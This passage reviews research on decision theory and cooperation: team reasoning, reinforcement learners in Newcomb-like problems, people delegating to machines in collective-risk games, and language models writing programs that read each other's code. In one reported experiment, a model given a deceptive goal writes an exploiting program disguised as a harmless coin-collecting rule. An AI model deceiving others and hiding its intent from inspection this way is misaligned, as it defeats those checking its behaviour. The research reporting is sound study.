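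The sceptic also points out that Ann could break the link and defect, which the defender calls the hardest question. Breaking her commitment would harm Bob but, it seems, not Ann herself. The defender suggests that some joint commitments may be irrational for either party to break, but then makes only the weaker claim that players *may* see their decisions as linked. That is enough to show that cooperation is consistent with maximizing expected payoff if a link exists. Copies of a program are linked because the same code produces both moves, but strangers' decisions would have to be linked in some other way.

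### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed the theory of team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" She works out which combination of moves is best for the group, in effect what a single planner would choose for both players, and then does her part. The theory doesn't require any link between the players' choices.

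Their favourite example is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. High seems obviously right, but if a player asks what *she* should do, the answer depends on what she expects the other to do. If she expects Low, Low is her best move, so Low for both is a Nash equilibrium. A team reasoner compares the pairs of moves and chooses High. Altruism wouldn't help, because the players' interests already coincide, so team reasoning isn't just ordinary reasoning by people who care about each other's payoffs.

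In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a team that wants the highest total payoff will have both members cooperate. However, Ann may not know whether Bob is reasoning as a member of the team. Suppose each player does so with probability g and otherwise defects. If team reasoners cooperate, the average payoff per player is 2g, which is more than the 0 from general defection whenever g is above 0. But the team reasoners themselves average only 3g − 1. At a g of 0.2, they average −0.4 while the others average 0.6. Bacharach's theory allows for this uncertainty, but a team that counts only the total will still have its members cooperate at a loss to themselves. Sugden adds the condition that members have some assurance that others will do their part.

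A causal decision theorist will ask why Ann should think as a member of a team when she could gain 1 by thinking for herself. Gold and Sugden reply that a theory of rational choice has to start from some agent, either a person or a group, and can't itself establish which is right. Bacharach treated the question as largely psychological, since people don't usually choose between "I" and "we" by calculating which will benefit them more. A planner who can't offer a contract or a mediator might therefore try to persuade both players to see themselves as a team, but if she persuades only one, the other can exploit that player.

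## What happens when people and trained AI systems delegate?

A planner can also train a delegate by rewarding its choices instead of writing instructions. Developers train many AI systems with this method, called reinforcement learning. The planner decides what earns a reward, but the delegate may have its own way of working out which choice will earn the most.

### Whose decision rule governs the delegate?

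In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) analyses an agent that makes whichever choice it expects an overseer to score highest. The overseer scores each choice by how valuable she expects the outcome to be. The agent has a decision rule for pursuing a high score, and the overseer has one for estimating value. Which rule the agent's behaviour follows depends on what the overseer observes before scoring.

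Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90 percent of the time, and the overseer counts the agent's money before scoring. The score then depends only on the money, whichever rule the overseer follows. An EDT agent one-boxes because it expects $900,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing. A CDT agent two-boxes because it reasons that taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever the overseer will count.

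Now suppose she sees only which boxes the agent took, not the money. If she follows EDT, she scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. Even a CDT agent then one-boxes, because its choice causes the score. If she follows CDT and thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, she scores one-boxing at 500,000 and two-boxing at 501,000, and even an EDT agent two-boxes.

| What the overseer observes | CDT agent | EDT agent |
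|---|---|---|
| The money | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| Only the choice, and she follows EDT | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| Only the choice, and she follows CDT | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |

An overseer who believes in CDT agrees, once the agent has taken both boxes, that it probably got only $1,000. But if she scores two-boxing by that estimate, she will train the agent to one-box. To train it to two-box, which she considers rational, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates of the agent's winnings.

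A planner who wants her own decision rule to govern the delegate should therefore score its choices before she sees the results. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If she looks at both the choice and the results, her rule and the delegate's can both matter, and she has to make sure they agree. His analysis also assumes that the delegate already has a model of its situation, but a delegate that learns by trial and error has no such model.

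### What a learner settles on

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that simple learners learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, however, what a learner finds out depends on the predictor's prediction.

If the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy of 90 percent, a learner that tries both acts many times will learn to one-box, because one-boxing earns far more on average. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) regard a different predictor as more realistic for AI. It knows the agent's policy (the probability of each act) but not which act the agent will draw. Someone who has read a program's code could be in this position.

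In their version, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are:

One-boxing: 10p

Two-boxing: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But at any given value of p, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. When p is 0.9, for example, two-boxing averages 14 and one-boxing averages 9. A learner that keeps a running estimate of what each act earns, and increasingly picks the act with the higher estimate, will therefore shift towards two-boxing. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the learner ends up with 5.

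Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it prescribes is the best one available given the rewards that arise when the agent follows that policy. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here. The proof assumes that the learner never stops trying both acts. A learner that stops early could stay with one-boxing because it would never discover that two-boxing yields more reward, and it would then earn twice as much as one that keeps trying both acts.

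The result extends to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two players who follow the same policy but draw their moves separately. Bell and colleagues point out that a policy is then ratifiable only if it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, so only mutual defection qualifies. Under the standard payoffs, if both players cooperate with probability 0.9, cooperating averages 1.7 and defecting 2.7, so the learner moves towards defection and ends up with 0. This happens even though the other player's behaviour depends completely on the learner's policy, because the learner compares single acts. A planner who submits a program chooses a whole policy, and the planner's payoff reflects how others respond to it.

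In other problems, a learner may never settle. In Death in Damascus, the best policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimated value can't adopt that policy, so it keeps switching between the cities.

Developers could make a similar mistake when testing a product. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so careful driving looks better in the test. But once many careful cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. The test misses this because it compares two ways of driving on a given day, whereas the company is choosing a policy that other drivers will come to know.

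An agent can avoid this problem by evaluating whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent of this kind. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it picks the policy with the best worst-case result. In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box 10 or nothing. The agent chooses its probability p of one-boxing, and a predictor with accuracy q reads this policy:

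Chance that the predictor expects one-boxing = p(2q − 1) + (1 − q)

Average payoff = 10 × [p(2q − 1) + (1 − q)] + (1 − p)

If the predictor's accuracy is q, always one-boxing is worth 10q and always two-boxing is worth 11 − 10q, so one-boxing is better when q is above 0.55. When q is 0.9, one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing is worth 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the better policy at every level of accuracy.

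This is less of an advance over the learners in the earlier paper than it may seem. The programmers gave the agent the payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. It also had no competing hypotheses about the predictor, so its caution about worst cases seems to have played no part. The agent solved the same problem as the planner who acts before the prediction, with smaller sums of money. The result doesn't show whether a learner could discover the value of one-boxing from experience. Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn to predict the reward of a whole policy, but say it isn't yet clear how practical these methods are.

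### People who instruct a machine in advance

People sometimes behave more selfishly when they act through others than when they act directly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people divided money through human agents. The participants tended to pick the agents who gave away least, apparently to deflect blame.

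In experiments by Celso de Melo and colleagues, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues also describe, people cooperated more in a social dilemma when they programmed a machine to act for them. The proposed explanation is that programming makes people consider long-term consequences. In another experiment, people were fairer when they acted through machines, but they were just as fair when they stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation. This suggests that the increase in fairness comes more from planning ahead than from using a machine.

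Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested delegation in the collective-risk dilemma. Six players each start with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with 90 percent probability. Some participants played directly, some picked one of five machines to play for them, and others set up a machine by choosing how it would respond to the group's earlier contributions. Nobody could change a machine once the game began.

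Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran a larger version online with 460 people in groups of four. The target was 80 and the risk of losing everything was 50 percent. Players in some groups chose among three amounts each round, and players in others chose among five. The table shows how many groups reached the target. For the later experiment, it combines both conditions and counts only the first of two games.

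| Experiment | Acting directly | Through a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues, choice of five machines | 8 of 12 (67%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues, own settings | 8 of 12 (67%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Terrucha and colleagues | 37 of 44 (84%) | 42 of 71 (59%) |

The first experiment slightly favours delegation. With the two kinds of machine combined, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in delegation's favour about one time in six. The second experiment favours direct play. With five amounts to choose from, 91 percent of the groups that played directly reached the target, compared with about half of those that delegated. With three amounts, the difference was not statistically significant.

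The machines in the second experiment contributed in more rounds than people did, and with three amounts to choose from, they overshot the target, with an average of about 92 units in the fund. Their problem was imprecision rather than selfishness, and it mattered because a group that collects 78 units fails, just like one that collects none. People who play directly can see that the fund is a few units short and make up the difference, but someone who has programmed a machine has to hope that its rules fit whatever the other machines do.

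Delegation seemed to make people more resilient to failure. Terrucha and colleagues gave participants an unannounced second game and let those who had delegated reprogram their machines. Delegators whose groups had failed then programmed larger contributions. Among the groups that played directly, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded. This may be because people who write rules in advance don't react in anger to a free-rider. They may also regard a low contribution by someone else's machine as a programming error.

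Fernández Domingos and colleagues likewise suggest that a machine works as a commitment device that keeps its owner from giving in to temptation or retaliating after a disappointment. They also had some groups design their own machines. These groups did equally well, so the small menu of machines probably doesn't explain the result.

Participants in both experiments couldn't see how the others had instructed their machines, and the machines responded only to earlier contributions. Hidden instructions shouldn't produce cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but the collective-risk dilemma has different incentives. In the first experiment, if the other five players give 20 units each, the sixth can give 20 and keep 20 for certain, or give nothing and expect only 4. Contributing is in her interest even if nobody can see her commitment. With a risk of 50 percent, she expects 20 either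 way. Hidden delegation's success in the first experiment is therefore compatible with the theory, but it doesn't show that hidden delegation would work in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

How people treat a machine also depends on whom they think it represents. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,198 participants, who reciprocated much more with a machine if they knew that a person would receive its earnings. People may also misjudge a cooperative machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues formed groups of three people and three machines, and 69 percent of these groups reached the target. In the groups that failed, 80 percent of the people thought the humans had contributed more, although the machines had contributed slightly more. Most of those who had delegated in the other groups said they would rather play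 for themselves next time.

### Language models that write and read programs

Programs that can read each other's code come closer to the theory of program equilibrium. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether language models understand such programs. They gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent when they replaced all names with meaningless ones. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

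They then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received the other's full code. After each match, the models could study their opponent's code and write a new program, for a total of ten matches. The researchers gave each model one of three goals: to maximize its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where it helped.

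All three types generally scored best against the cooperative type. The other two exploited it only moderately, because it usually wrote programs with defences. A simulated population in which successful types spread could become stable with only cooperative types or only deceptive ones.

Visible code seems to have mattered less than the theory would suggest. The programs analysed each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied on their opponents' past moves. Many ended up as variants of tit for tat, which needs no access to code. The models writing the programs did keep responding to the code they saw, since a second model judged that only about 10 percent of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. But each match had ten rounds, so players could reward and punish each other without reading any code, and the experiment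 doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from transparency.

Full access to the other program's code protects a planner only if her program can tell what the other program will do. In a second game, two players collect coins on a grid. A player who takes the other's coin gains 1 point, and the other loses 2. A model with the deceptive goal noticed that its opponent followed a simple, predictable rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and exploit it, and gave instructions to disguise this as an ordinary rule for walking to the nearest coin. The opponent's program had access to the code but checked it only for an irrelevant feature.

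Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 models to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The models didn't coordinate on what to write, so programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would almost certainly have defected. The programs the models wrote cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves over 20 rounds, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the round before. This supports the idea that programs can cooperate even when their code differs. However, the prompt suggested starting cooperatively and using tit for tat as a fallback, and neither model was trying to exploit the other.

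*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) develops a related approach in which language models interpret other agents' policies and use written feedback to improve their own.

Cooperation rates from such experiments may depend on details of the setup. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check for this, and proposes a test that keeps the Prisoner's Dilemma the same while varying the model's persona, the wording of the rules and the format of its memory. The treatment of errors can also affect the rates, because the test counts an answer as a defection if the software can't interpret it after one retry.

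*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* uses strategies written as short plain-English texts instead of code, and everyone can read them. A language model applies one player's text to the other's to decide whether the first player shares 60 units equally or keeps them all. Each pair plays twice, with the roles reversed. Because each additional unit is worth less to a player than the last, the combined payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both keep everything. If only one shares, that player gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55.

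In a tournament of nine strategies interpreted by Claude Opus 4.6, players shared in 55 of 81 decisions. The winner was "Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, because four of the nine strategies took everything from it. The strategy that always took came last, because only the unconditional sharer shared with it. These results fit the theory's prediction that conditional cooperation does well when everyone can read the strategies. As the theory also predicts, there is still an equilibrium in which everybody takes.

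The tournament relies on the interpreter's judgement instead of proof. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule is consistent with both sharing and taking. Löb's theorem settles this question for two FairBots, but here the interpreter, a language model, chose to share. A planner who submits such a text therefore depends on how the interpreter reads it. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the original interpreter on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the readings were fairly stable, at least for texts that weren't written to mislead.

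Planners would still have to choose among cooperative strategies. One strategy in the tournament takes from anyone who shares with exploiters, including the unconditional sharer. Another takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer, so the two punish each other. The researcher simulated populations from 2,000 random starting mixtures, strongly favoring successful strategies. The first strategy prevailed in about 80 percent of the simulations, and the unconditional sharer almost disappeared. In the rest, the second strategy prevailed and the unconditional sharer survived.
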